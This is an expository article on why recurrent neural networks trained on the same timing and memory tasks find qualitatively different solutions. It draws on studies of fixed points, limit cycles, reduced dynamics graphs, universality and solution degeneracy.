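# The different solutions that recurrent neural networks find for the same task

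## What does it mean for two networks to solve the same task in different ways?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose internal state at each time step depends on its previous state and the current input. This dependence gives the network a memory, so it suits tasks that unfold over time, such as holding a number in memory or producing a rhythm. Training starts from random connection weights and adjusts them until the network produces the outputs the task requires. It does not determine how the network computes those outputs, so two networks with the same design, the same training and the same near-perfect score can compute them in quite different ways.

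This question matters most in neuroscience, where researchers train RNNs to guess how brain circuits work. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three timing and memory tasks and found several kinds of solution to each task. To interpret this finding, we need terms for describing what a network does and a rule for deciding when two networks do it differently.

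### A network as a moving point

The activity of every neuron in a network at one moment is a list of numbers, which is also a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, called the network's state space. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a pendulum. Two numbers, position and velocity, describe the pendulum's state, so a swing traces a curve in a plane. In an RNN, the weights determine which way the point moves from each location, and inputs change its path.

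A fixed point is a state that the network stays in when no input arrives. If nearby states flow back to it, it can serve as a memory. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a network of 1,000 neurons to remember three bits. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrived at random on three channels, and three outputs had to show the sign of the latest pulse on each. Without anyone designing them, the trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, and also saddles, which are fixed points that draw the state in from most directions and push it away along one or a few. When a pulse flipped a bit, the state passed near a saddle on its way from one memory to the next.

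A slow point is a state that the network leaves very slowly, like a pendulum released almost upright. If the trial ends before the state has drifted far, a slow point stores information about as well as a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak find both kinds of point by minimising $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$, where $\dot{x} = F(x)$ is the velocity of the state. This quantity is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow one.

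A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the network repeats indefinitely, and nearby states usually converge to it. A network that outputs a steady sine wave follows such a loop. A line attractor is a line of fixed or slow points along which a network can store a continuous quantity. If the task is to keep a running total of noisy numbers, each number moves the state some distance along the line, where it stays until the next number arrives. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) describe line attractors as the usual outcome when the network must total one of two input streams and ignore the other.

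The last term is bifurcation, a change in the kind of dynamics a network has as its weights vary smoothly. For example, when the gain on a microphone near its own loudspeaker is increased smoothly, the system stays silent until the gain passes a certain level, then begins to oscillate, which we hear as a howl.

### Universality and underspecification

Vyas and colleagues note that brain circuits are hard to experiment on because measurements are expensive, novel conditions are hard to arrange, and nobody knows the circuits' exact equations. A trained RNN runs quickly, accepts any input, and has known equations. So researchers train one on a task that an animal performs, work out its mechanism, and treat that mechanism as a hypothesis about how the animal does the task.

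Using a trained network to explain how a brain solves a task requires a reason to expect the two to share a mechanism. Qian and Pehlevan point out that the standard training methods bear little resemblance to learning in biological circuits, so a shared way of learning can't be that reason, but the shared task might be. Universality is the claim that networks trained on the same task converge on the same mechanism whatever their starting weights or design. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) explain why universality would be so useful. If the task determines some property of the dynamics, brain circuits that solve the same task should have that property too, however different their hardware.

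Turner and colleagues call universality an implicit assumption of the field, and it still appears in the literature. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, states that "networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". A few months earlier, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reported several distinct internal structures for the same task and the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The two statements conflict only if they are read as applying to every task.

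In machine learning, this problem is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The training data and the loss then don't determine which model training produces. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two adjustable parameters. Case counts from the early weeks determine little beyond the growth rate, so many pairs of parameter values fit equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

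### When do two solutions differ?

Weights are a poor guide to whether two networks solve a task differently, because renumbering a network's neurons rearranges the entries of its weight matrix without changing the computation. But if we compare only task performance, all successful networks are the same by definition.

Turner and colleagues use Aristotle's four causes to distinguish a network's architecture (the material cause), the dynamics or algorithm it runs (the formal cause), the training that produced it (the efficient cause) and its purpose (the final cause). They compare networks on the aspects that an experimenter could in principle measure in an animal. They count two networks as different solutions if they differ qualitatively in their activity on trained inputs or in their responses to untrained ones.

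The second half of this rule, about inputs not used in training, matters because a network's mechanism also determines how it responds to those inputs. A network that holds a memory at a fixed point and one that holds it at a slow point may be indistinguishable over the delays used in training. If the delay is ten times longer, only the network with the fixed point still holds the memory. If the aim is to explain how an animal does the task, that difference is part of the explanation.

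The word "qualitatively" leaves room for judgement. Settling at a point is qualitatively different from circling forever, but circling slightly faster is only a difference of degree. Some cases will be borderline, and Turner and colleagues don't claim to have a definition that resolves them. They ask researchers doing this sort of study to state openly what they count as the same solution.

### Two neurons and two steps

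Turner and colleagues also give an example small enough to work out by hand. Take two neurons with no input. Each step multiplies their joint state by the same 2-by-2 weight matrix:

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t$$

The state starts at (1, 0), with the first neuron active and the second silent, and must be (0, 1) after two steps. The task doesn't specify the state at step one or after step two.

A rotation solves the task. If $W$ rotates the plane by 45 degrees, the state goes from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) and then to (0, 1). A rotation of 225 degrees per step works just as well. The first step takes the state to about (−0.71, −0.71), and the second brings the total rotation to 450 degrees, a full circle plus 90 degrees, so the state again ends at (0, 1). Both networks have zero error, but after the first step their states are on opposite sides of the origin.

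Two steps together multiply the state by $A = W^2$. The first column of a matrix is the place to which it sends (1, 0), so the task requires that $A$ have first column (0, 1). It leaves the second column open. For the two rotations $A$ is a quarter turn, and their weight matrices are its two real square roots. Other choices of $A$ have more roots. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

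This matrix stretches vectors along the direction (4, −1) by a factor of 1 and vectors along (1, −1) by a factor of 4; these factors are its eigenvalues. A square root of $A$ must stretch the same two directions by 1 or −1 and by 2 or −2. The signs are free, so there are four real roots: $P$, $-P$, $Q$ and $-Q$, where

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -4/3 \\ 1/3 & 7/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -4 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

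Run the four networks side by side from (1, 0):

| Step | $P$ | $-P$ | $Q$ | $-Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (−2/3, −1/3) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−4/3, 7/3) | (4/3, −7/3) | (−4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| 4 | (−4, 5) | (−4, 5) | (−4, 5) | (−4, 5) |
| 5 | (−28/3, 31/3) | (28/3, −31/3) | (−12, 11) | (12, −11) |

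After an even number of steps, all four networks are in the same state, a power of $A$ times (1, 0), because they share the same $A$. An experimenter who recorded only even steps could not tell them apart, however long the recording. An odd number of steps adds one more factor of $W$, whose signs along the two stretched directions differ between the networks. The starting state has a component along each of these directions, so no two networks are ever in the same state at an odd step.

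So the weights can vary in two ways. The second column of $A$ can vary continuously, and for each $A$ there is a discrete choice of root. The discrete choice arises because a recurrent network uses the same $W$ at both steps, so $W$ must be a square root of $A$. If each step had its own weights, any $A$ with the right first column would work. Using the same $W$ twice also rules out some matrices. The most obvious candidate, the matrix that swaps the two neurons, has determinant −1, and no real matrix has a square with a negative determinant. In general, $A$ has two real roots if its eigenvalues are complex, four if they are distinct and positive, and none if one of them is negative. When Turner and colleagues ran gradient descent (the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss) from random starts, the solutions fell in the regions that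 this analysis predicts.

For any one invertible $A$, the roots are isolated from one another, but the whole set of solutions forms two sheets rather than four pieces. The state at step one, $(a, c)$, determines $W$ completely and can take any values as long as $c$ is not zero, so one sheet has $c$ positive and the other has $c$ negative. $P$ and $Q$ lie on the same sheet, and a path of perfect solutions joins them if $A$ may change along the way and pass through matrices that have no inverse, which Turner and colleagues leave out of their count. No such path joins $P$ to $-P$, because it would have to cross $c = 0$, where the second neuron receives nothing from the first and stays silent.

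A larger network has far more freedom in how it solves a task. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a linear network of $N$ neurons that receives a brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a fixed delay, with no constraint on the output at any other time. The network's $N^2 + 2N$ weights need to satisfy only one equation. They call the set of solutions "vastly degenerate" and ask why biological networks would have ended up with any particular one.

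### The nonlinear version

Linear networks can decay, explode or oscillate, but they can't have an isolated limit cycle or two separate stable memories. For those, Turner and colleagues turn to a two-neuron network in continuous time:

$$\dot{x} = -x + W\tanh(x), \qquad x(0) = (1, 0)$$

The term $-x$ makes activity leak away, and the function tanh squashes each neuron's output to between −1 and 1. The state must be at (0, 1) at time $T = 10$, and the loss is half the squared distance from that target:

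$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x(T) - (0, 1)|^2$$

They trained 10,000 of these networks, drawing each of the four weights at random between −1.5 and 1.5.

The successful networks reach the target in different ways. Some have a stable fixed point near the target, where the state settles. In others, the state follows a limit cycle that passes close to the target at time 10. In still others, activity grows, passes through the target at time 10, and then decays to zero. All of them give the right answer at time 10 but behave differently afterward. This difference meets the second half of the criterion, because training never tested what happens after time 10.

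Because these networks have only four weights, their solutions can be roughly mapped. Turner and colleagues picked one example of each of the three kinds of solution and drew a plane through those points in the four-dimensional space of weights. The plane captures 94% of the variance among all the solutions, compared with 95% for the first two principal components, which is the most any plane can capture. On the plane, some of the low-loss solutions form a continuous band, while others sit on separate islands. Islands that look separate might be connected through the two dimensions the plane leaves out, but the separation is consistent with what happens in training, where networks from different random starts end up in different places and stay there.

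The low-loss band contains more than one kind of network. Near the origin tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the dynamics there depend on the eigenvalues of $W$. If both have real parts below 1, activity near zero dies out. If a real eigenvalue passes 1, two new fixed points appear, one on either side of the origin. If the real part of a complex pair passes 1, the state spirals outwards until the flattening of tanh limits its growth, producing a limit cycle. Turner and colleagues drew these boundaries on their map and found that one of them crosses the band. A series of small weight changes can therefore lead from one good network to another with a different kind of dynamics, while the loss stays low throughout. Turner and colleagues contrast this with the epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues, whose solutions lie on a single connected surface that no bifurcation crosses.

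The kinds of solution that networks find depend on the neuron as well as the task. Turner and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, in place of tanh. The limit cycles disappeared, because the network's equation rules them out however the network is trained. Doubling every activity in such a ReLU network also doubles every speed, so a closed loop would have copies at every size, and no single loop could attract the states around it. Some ReLU networks settled at non-zero fixed points, as tanh networks can, and others swelled and faded, which was uncommon with tanh. In the rest, the state passed through the target and kept growing without limit, which can't happen in a tanh network because its neurons' outputs never exceed 1.

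## Which solutions did Turner, Dabholkar and Barak find?

The two-neuron network has only four weights, so its solutions can be drawn on a map. A vanilla network of 50 neurons has 2,500 recurrent weights, too many to map this way. A harder task could have more solutions, because it may allow more algorithms, or fewer, because perhaps only one algorithm can meet all its requirements. Turner and colleagues studied this question using three tasks from the neuroscience literature.

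### The tasks and the training

In interval reproduction, also known as Ready-Set-Go, the network receives a Ready pulse and then, 20 to 50 time steps later, a Set pulse on a separate channel. It must then wait the same number of steps before emitting a Go pulse. In *A unitary mechanism underlies adaptation to both local and global environmental statistics*, human participants did this task by watching two flashes 500 to 900 milliseconds apart and trying to press a key after an equal interval.

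In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses with different amplitudes, each between 2 and 10, separated by a variable delay of up to 24 steps. Fifteen steps after the second pulse, it must output +1 if the second pulse was larger and −1 if the first was. The correct output does not depend on the length of the delay.

The interval discrimination task comes from Bi and Zhou's *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019). The network receives two identical pulses and must compare the time from the start of the trial to the first pulse with the time between the pulses. Each interval lasts 10 to 30 steps, and the two are never equal. The sign of the output shows which interval was longer.

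Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla networks on each task, with 20, 30, 40 or 50 neurons. They trained each network on 512 random trials until its mean squared error fell to 0.0001. This threshold is strict, since a network that never responded in the interval reproduction task would have an error of about 0.025, or 250 times the threshold, because the Go pulse takes up only five of the 200 steps in a trial.

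Turner and colleagues describe the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) as identical, so the networks should differ only by chance, mainly in their starting weights. But the number of neurons varied, and they didn't analyse how it affects the kind of solution, so some of the variety they found may come from network size.

### Two ways to reproduce an interval

To see what a network was doing, Turner and colleagues plotted its activity in the plane where the activity varied most. They then tested the network with values above the trained range, such as intervals longer than 50 steps. Two of their example networks reproduce intervals in clearly different ways.

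One network uses the same path through state space for both intervals. The Ready pulse in effect starts a countdown from the longest trained interval, and the network emits Go at the end of the path. The Set pulse moves the state to an earlier point, and the countdown resumes from there.

The timing is right only if that point is the correct distance from the end. Suppose the full countdown takes 55 steps. If Set arrives after 50 steps, with 5 left, it has to move the state back to where 50 are left. If it arrives after 40 steps, with 15 left, it has to move the state back to where 40 are left. So the same pulse must move the state by different amounts, depending on where the state is when the pulse arrives.

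During training, Set always arrives before the countdown ends. When Turner and colleagues stretched the first interval far enough, the countdown finished and the network emitted Go before Set had arrived. This premature Go came at a fixed time after Ready, however late Set was.

In the other network, the Set pulse sends the state into a different region, so the state follows separate paths during the two intervals. The path between Ready and Set is nearly circular. Tests with longer intervals showed that it leads into a limit cycle, which the state keeps circling if Set doesn't come. After each lap the network is back in the same state, so it can't distinguish an interval from the same interval plus one lap, just as a clock face looks the same at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m.

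Both networks reproduce intervals of 20 to 50 steps accurately. Plots of their training activity give some indication of how they will fail on longer intervals, but not of other failures. For example, a Set pulse delivered after Go can trigger a second output.

### Two ways to hold an amplitude in memory

In delayed discrimination, the network has to remember the amplitude of the first pulse until the second pulse arrives. In one example network, the state moves after the first pulse to a slow point that depends on the amplitude, and almost stops there. In another, the state settles into a limit cycle and keeps moving throughout the delay.

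Because the delay varies from trial to trial, the second pulse can arrive when the oscillating memory state is anywhere on its loop. Within the trained range, the comparison is still correct from every position, and the output does not oscillate. When Turner and colleagues increased the amplitudes and delays beyond that range, the output began to oscillate too.

Later work suggests that whether networks use slow points or limit cycles depends heavily on the details of training. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks on a similar task, in which the network receives one of two cues and must report it after a delay. They found both mechanisms, and limit cycles were more common with longer delays.

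To explain this, they analysed a minimal model of each mechanism. In each model, training fails if the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) exceeds a maximum. As the delay $T$ grows, this maximum falls roughly as $T^{-4}$ to $T^{-5}$ for slow points, but only as $T^{-2}$ to $T^{-3}$ for limit cycles, so doubling the delay cuts it by a factor of about 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At a fixed learning rate, networks can therefore learn limit cycles but not slow points over some range of delays.

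When Kurtkaya and colleagues made a small change to the task, requiring the output to return to zero briefly after the response, slow-point solutions disappeared even at short delays. The mechanism can also change during training. In a simpler task, where the network only had to wait and then respond, one network first formed a line of slow points and later replaced it with a limit cycle.

These results are consistent with Turner and colleagues' finding that both mechanisms can arise under the same settings. But they mean that the proportion of networks with each mechanism in any such sample depends on the delays, the learning rate and when training stopped, as well as on the task.

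The interval discrimination networks also vary. One network uses a single path for both intervals, like the countdown network. Another oscillates and has a separate path for each interval. The two networks respond very differently to intervals outside the trained range, but Turner and colleagues found it less clear how those responses follow from the paths.

### From a network to a graph

Comparing plots by eye works for a few examples, but not for 1,200 networks. Earlier studies often classified networks by their fixed points. That doesn't suit these tasks, where much of the computation happens while the state is moving from one place to another. Turner and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that turns each network into a small diagram, the reduced dynamics graph. Turner and colleagues build it as follows:

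1. Run the network without input from a chosen starting state, and record the path as a chain of nodes. Each node holds a state and the network's output in that state.
2. Inject the task's inputs at suitable points along the path, and note the state that the network jumps to each time.
3. From each of these new states, run the network without input until it enters a cycle or nearly stops. This can take much longer than a trial.
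4. Attach the new path to the graph with an arrow labelled with the input that led to it.
5. If the new path runs into an existing one, merge them from that point on.
6. Compress the finished graph with a set of local rules, each of which simplifies a pattern of up to four nodes, until no rule applies.

The merging step needs a rule for deciding when two paths have become one. Distance alone won't do. In the slow-point memory, two states can lie very close together and still store different amplitudes, because neither is moving toward the other. The algorithm therefore compares distance with speed. If $v(h)$ is the distance that state $h$ moves in one step, the score for two states is

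$$\text{score}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{2\,\lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert}{v(h_1) + v(h_2)}$$

The score is the distance between the states divided by their average speed, or roughly the number of steps it would take to cross the gap. Two states 0.1 apart score 0.5 if each moves 0.2 per step, but 100 if each moves 0.001. The algorithm merges two paths when the score stays below a threshold over a run of steps. It compares paths that end in a cycle only with each other.

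After compression, each node represents a region of state space whose states produce the same output and share the same past and future responses to input. In the circling network's graph, the limit cycle appears as a node with a no-input arrow leading back to itself. In the countdown network's graph, the Set arrow leads back to its own node, because Set leaves the state on the same path. The premature response appears in this graph as a route from Ready to Go that doesn't pass through Set.

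Compression discards durations. The graph of an interval reproduction network shows that Go can follow Set, but not that the second interval matches the first, as the task requires. Turner and colleagues accept this loss because the graph still separates the main kinds of solution, and a user who wants to keep the durations can change the compression rules.

The user also chooses the merging threshold and the inputs. A lower threshold generally gives a more detailed graph. Injecting every input at every state would make the number of paths grow exponentially, so Turner and colleagues used only sequences consistent with the task, such as one Ready and one Set per trial. The graph can therefore miss behaviour that only other sequences would produce. Because all these choices affect which networks get the same graph, the number of types depends partly on the method.

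### How many types, and how common?

The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few common graphs. Turner and colleagues also trained 400 GRU and 400 LSTM networks on interval reproduction. These networks have gates that control what they keep in memory. The last column of the table shows how well activity on trained inputs predicts a network's type, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

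| Task | Design | Most common types | Share of networks | Prediction (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | Vanilla | 4 | 93% | 0.37 |
| Delayed discrimination | Vanilla | 8 | 69% | 0.46 |
| Interval discrimination | Vanilla | 4 | 88% | 0.45 |
| Interval reproduction | GRU | 5 | 87% | 0.61 |
| Interval reproduction | LSTM | 5 | 87% | 0.52 |

Delayed discrimination appears to have the most varied solutions, since even eight types leave out almost a third of the networks. Some of this variety may come from the algorithm. The task has more kinds of input than the other two because the amplitudes vary, and Turner and colleagues note that its graphs were less compressed as a result. Less compressed graphs keep more detail, so two of them can differ in more ways.

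These counts also don't measure how varied solutions are in general. Turner and colleagues say their three tasks emphasised variability, and on a fourth, context-dependent integration, they found that solutions differed only in degree.

The solutions were only partly universal across network designs. Some types appeared in vanilla, GRU and LSTM networks, while others were specific to certain designs. The most common type among the GRU networks did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks, according to the paper's main text, though a figure caption describes it as rare there. A researcher who trained only GRUs, even 400 of them, would therefore think this solution was typical, although vanilla networks almost never find it.

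### Can activity during the task reveal the type?

Building the graph requires running a network for a very long time and injecting inputs at chosen states, which nobody can do with an animal's brain. An experimenter mostly has recordings of an animal doing the task it was trained on. Turner and colleagues therefore tested whether this kind of data is enough to identify a network's type.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak summarised each network's activity on trained inputs with measurements taken only from periods when no input was arriving. For interval reproduction, the measurements described the path of activity from Ready to Set and the collection of paths from Set to Go. Some measured the shape of a single path, such as how sharply it curves and whether it slows down, since a path that keeps curving without slowing may be approaching a limit cycle. Others compared the two periods, for example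 by the angle between their paths and how well a flat boundary separates them.

Turner and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the type from these measurements. They trained it on a random 90% of the networks, used it to predict the types of the other 10%, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

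$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of correct predictions, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how common each type is and how often the classifier predicts it. Kappa corrects for chance because a classifier can score well just by favouring a common type. If chance would give 40% correct and the classifier gets 62%, kappa is 0.22/0.60, or about 0.37.

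The vanilla networks' values of 0.37 to 0.46 are well above chance but far from perfect. On a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.37 is "fair", 0.45 and 0.46 are "moderate", and the GRU networks' 0.61 is barely "substantial". McHugh, writing about agreement between people who collect clinical data, considers these labels too generous and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. That stricter standard seems right for an experimenter who wants to know which solution a particular animal uses, but even 0.37 is clear evidence that the activity contains some information about the type.

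In interval reproduction, the classifier often confused the two most common types, whose dynamics are similar during the trained intervals and differ only after Go. The measurements for this task stop at Go, so they could hardly have separated the two. Training trials continue for at least 70 steps after Go, and measurements from that period might work better. In interval discrimination, the overall kappa was 0.45, but the classifier could make the important distinction between solutions with limit cycles and those without.

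Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measurements was somewhat arbitrary, so other measurements of the same activity might reveal more. Still, activity on trained inputs only partly revealed what a network would do on other inputs, even though they tried many measurements and had complete, noise-free access to every neuron, which no animal experiment offers.

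## Why do some tasks lead to one solution and others to several?

Two years before Turner and colleagues published their results, Maheswaranathan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a larger survey. They trained thousands of networks on three tasks and found that almost all the networks trained on the same task worked in the same way, despite some visible differences. Both groups used standard network designs and training, so the disagreement must come from the tasks, the tests or the details of the training.

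### The case for universality

Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the network's design (vanilla, GRU, LSTM and a simpler gated network), the function each neuron applies to its input (tanh or ReLU), the number of neurons (64, 128 or 256), and the strength of a penalty on large weights. This gave 96 configurations. They tuned the learning rate and other training settings separately for each configuration, then trained it from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

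The first task was the three-bit memory task that Sussillo and Barak had used, usually called the flip-flop task. In the second, a constant input specified a frequency, and the network had to output a sine wave at that frequency. The third was context-dependent integration, in which the network received two noisy streams of numbers and a cue, and had to report the running total of only the cued stream.

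The networks were first compared by their representational geometry, the shape and arrangement of their activity patterns. The main measure keeps the directions in which each network's activity varies most, then finds the linear transformation that makes two networks' activity correlate best. By this measure, the networks differed systematically according to their design and activation function. But the measure was a poor guide to what the networks could do. In one comparison on the integration task, a trained tanh network was more similar to an untrained ReLU network than to a trained one.

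The fixed points were much more uniform. For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times from just beside each of its fixed points and recorded where the state ended up. All designs produced very similar graphs of fixed points and transitions, with the same eight stable fixed points and saddles that Sussillo and Barak had found. In sine-wave networks, each input frequency had a single, slightly unstable fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state followed. Close to this point, the state rotated at about the required frequency. On the integration task, every design produced an approximate line attractor.

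The method for comparing flip-flop networks works only if they have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those that didn't have the most common number. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they were also the ones most likely to use a different mechanism, so the comparison somewhat overstates how uniform the networks were. Even so, over 90% had the same number of fixed points, whereas Turner and colleagues needed four types to cover 93% of their vanilla networks on interval reproduction. (Having the same number of fixed points is, admittedly, a weaker condition than having the same graph.)

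The integration networks also differed from one another. The arrangement of points along the line attractor depended on whether the neurons used tanh or ReLU. Vanilla networks integrated their input along a single direction in state space, while gated networks used many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write only of "hints of universality".

### Why the two studies disagree

Turner and colleagues suggest that the disagreement probably arose because they chose different tasks and tested their networks on unexpected inputs. The unexpected inputs can't be the whole explanation, because fixed points determine much of what a network does outside its training range. If some of the flip-flop networks had stored memories that eventually faded, a careful analysis of their fixed points should have revealed it.

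The choice of task looks more important. Turner and colleagues also trained several vanilla networks on context-dependent integration, and every one formed an approximate line attractor. They then tested these networks on five specially designed input sequences that each summed to zero, so any nonzero final output was an error. The size of the errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error, but the differences were only of degree. They also measured five properties of each network's dynamics near the middle of the line attractor, which correlated only weakly with one another and with the errors. The networks therefore differed in many largely separate ways without falling into distinct types.

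The same group therefore found one kind of solution on the integration task and several on each of its own three tasks, using untrained inputs in both cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the group described the integration networks with these measurements rather than with reduced dynamics graphs. Still, it is the best evidence that the task accounts for much of the disagreement.

Turner and colleagues say they don't know why some tasks allow several solutions and others don't, but they conjecture that it may depend on how often a task requires an informative output. The tasks in the earlier survey require one at every moment, whereas theirs require one only once, at the end of the trial.

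The conjecture is plausible because a network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activity, so any requirement on the output also constrains the state. In the integration task, states that represent different totals have to differ at every step. When the input is zero, the state must also stop moving in any direction that affects the output. These requirements come close to describing a line attractor. In interval reproduction, the output is zero until the Go pulse, so before then the network can count down along a path or go around in a circle, as long as the movement doesn't affect the output.

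The two-step linear example shows the same effect in an extreme form. If the task also specified the state at step one, with the second neuron active, it would have one solution instead of infinitely many.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, published in May 2026, is a harder case for the conjecture. The study trained 20 networks to oscillate in one of four frequency bands and to switch bands when a brief pulse arrived. The loss covered 4 of the 4.5 seconds between switches, so the output was constrained for most of that time. The solutions still varied in how the three faster rhythms shared neurons, although every network used a separate population of neurons to produce the slowest rhythm, theta (4 to 7 Hz).

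The loss for these networks measured only the proportion of the output's power in the correct band, which left the wave's size, shape and timing unspecified. So if the conjecture is right, "informative" has to mean that the task specifies the output's value at each moment, not just that the output counts towards the score. It is also possible that the variation here is finer, since two networks can use different neurons for a rhythm and still have similar fixed points.

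### Do harder tasks have fewer solutions?

The conjecture resembles the contravariance principle, a more general idea that Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024. A harder task imposes more constraints, so fewer networks of a given size can satisfy them all, and the networks that do are more likely to resemble one another. Requiring a specific output at every moment is one way to add constraints.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point out that the original principle didn't precisely define either difficulty or the size of the solution set. They define a task's difficulty for a given layer as the smallest number of neurons in that layer whose nonlinearity the network must use to solve the task. They prove that if two networks have no redundant neurons and their final layers are equivalent up to a linear transformation, then the individual neurons in their earlier layers must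 also match, apart from rare exceptions.

This makes the principle precise, but it doesn't settle the question for recurrent networks. The main theorems are about networks in which activity passes once through a series of layers, though Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to carry over. A trained RNN may also have many more neurons than its task needs, in which case the assumption of no redundancy fails. Yamins and Nayebi leave open how closely real networks and brains satisfy that assumption.

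Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 vanilla networks on flip-flop memory, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination and path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and direction. They trained 50 networks per condition, usually with 128 neurons each, to the same error threshold. They then measured solution degeneracy, which is how much networks with equal task performance differ, in three ways.

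The measure of behavioural difference was the standard deviation of the networks' errors on trials twice as long as those in training (or, in delayed discrimination, with twice the delay). The measure of weight difference was the distance remaining between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after the neurons of one were renumbered to match the other as closely as possible.

For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which measures how differently two networks' activity evolves in time. DSA combines each network's activity over several successive time steps into one longer list of numbers, then fits a matrix $A$ that predicts the next list from the current one. The distance between networks $x$ and $y$ is

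$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

where $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two networks whose states move in the same way therefore have a small distance even if their activity is oriented differently in state space. Huang and colleagues averaged this distance over all pairs of networks. As a check, they split each network's own activity in two and compared the halves, which gave distances about ten times smaller than those between networks.

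The table shows what happened to the networks as each of four factors increased. Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it started with. Regularization here means a penalty that encourages the recurrent weights to be sparse or to have a simple, low-rank structure.

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
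| Task complexity | More alike | More varied | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | More varied | More varied |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularization | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics. Huang and colleagues made the tasks more complex mainly by having each network solve several independent copies at once, and the networks' dynamics became more alike on all four tasks. Lengthening the delay in delayed discrimination also made the dynamics more alike.

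By contrast, the weights differed more between networks trained on harder tasks. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts this, because networks can implement the same computation with reordered neurons, rescaled neurons, or redundant and unused ones. But the weight measure already corrects for reordering, and rescaling a tanh neuron changes what it computes, so of these only the redundant and unused neurons could explain the difference. Huang and colleagues propose instead that harder tasks force the weights to move further from their random starting values, which leaves them further apart after training. They found that the weights did move further on harder tasks.

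Huang and colleagues also added a second output to delayed discrimination, so that the networks had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as which was larger. The networks' dynamics and their behaviour on longer delays became more alike, and additional line attractors appeared. This fits the idea that a more informative output leaves less freedom. It is only indirect evidence for the conjecture about output timing, however, because the experiment changed how much the output had to convey rather than when it had to be informative. It also increased the number of outputs and the amount that the networks had to remember. A cleaner test would compare networks that must report the first amplitude throughout the delay with networks that must report it only at the end.

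The scale of DSA distances depends on the settings of the analysis, and Huang and colleagues kept those settings fixed only within each task. Their distances show whether one version of a task produces more variety than another version, but can't be used to rank different tasks. Delayed discrimination is the only one of the four tasks that doesn't need an informative output throughout, but we can't use these distances to test whether that matters by comparing it with the other three.

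The average distance between networks also doesn't show how many types of solution there are. Suppose half the networks use one mechanism and half use another, the two mechanisms are a distance of 1 apart, and networks with the same mechanism are identical. The average distance is then about 0.5, the same as if all the networks used one mechanism but each differed from every other by 0.5. Turner and colleagues would count two solutions in the first case and one in the second. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions to future work, so their results don't directly show that harder tasks have fewer types of solution.

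### Similar dynamics, different behaviour

Huang and colleagues controlled feature learning by dividing each network's output by a constant. The larger the constant, the more the internal activity has to change during training to produce the required output. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics on training trials more alike but their errors on longer trials more varied (second row of the table). This is a problem for identifying a network's solution from its activity during the task. On three of the four tasks, stronger feature learning also made the errors on longer trials larger on average. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks were overfitting, meaning that they had adapted too closely to the training trials.

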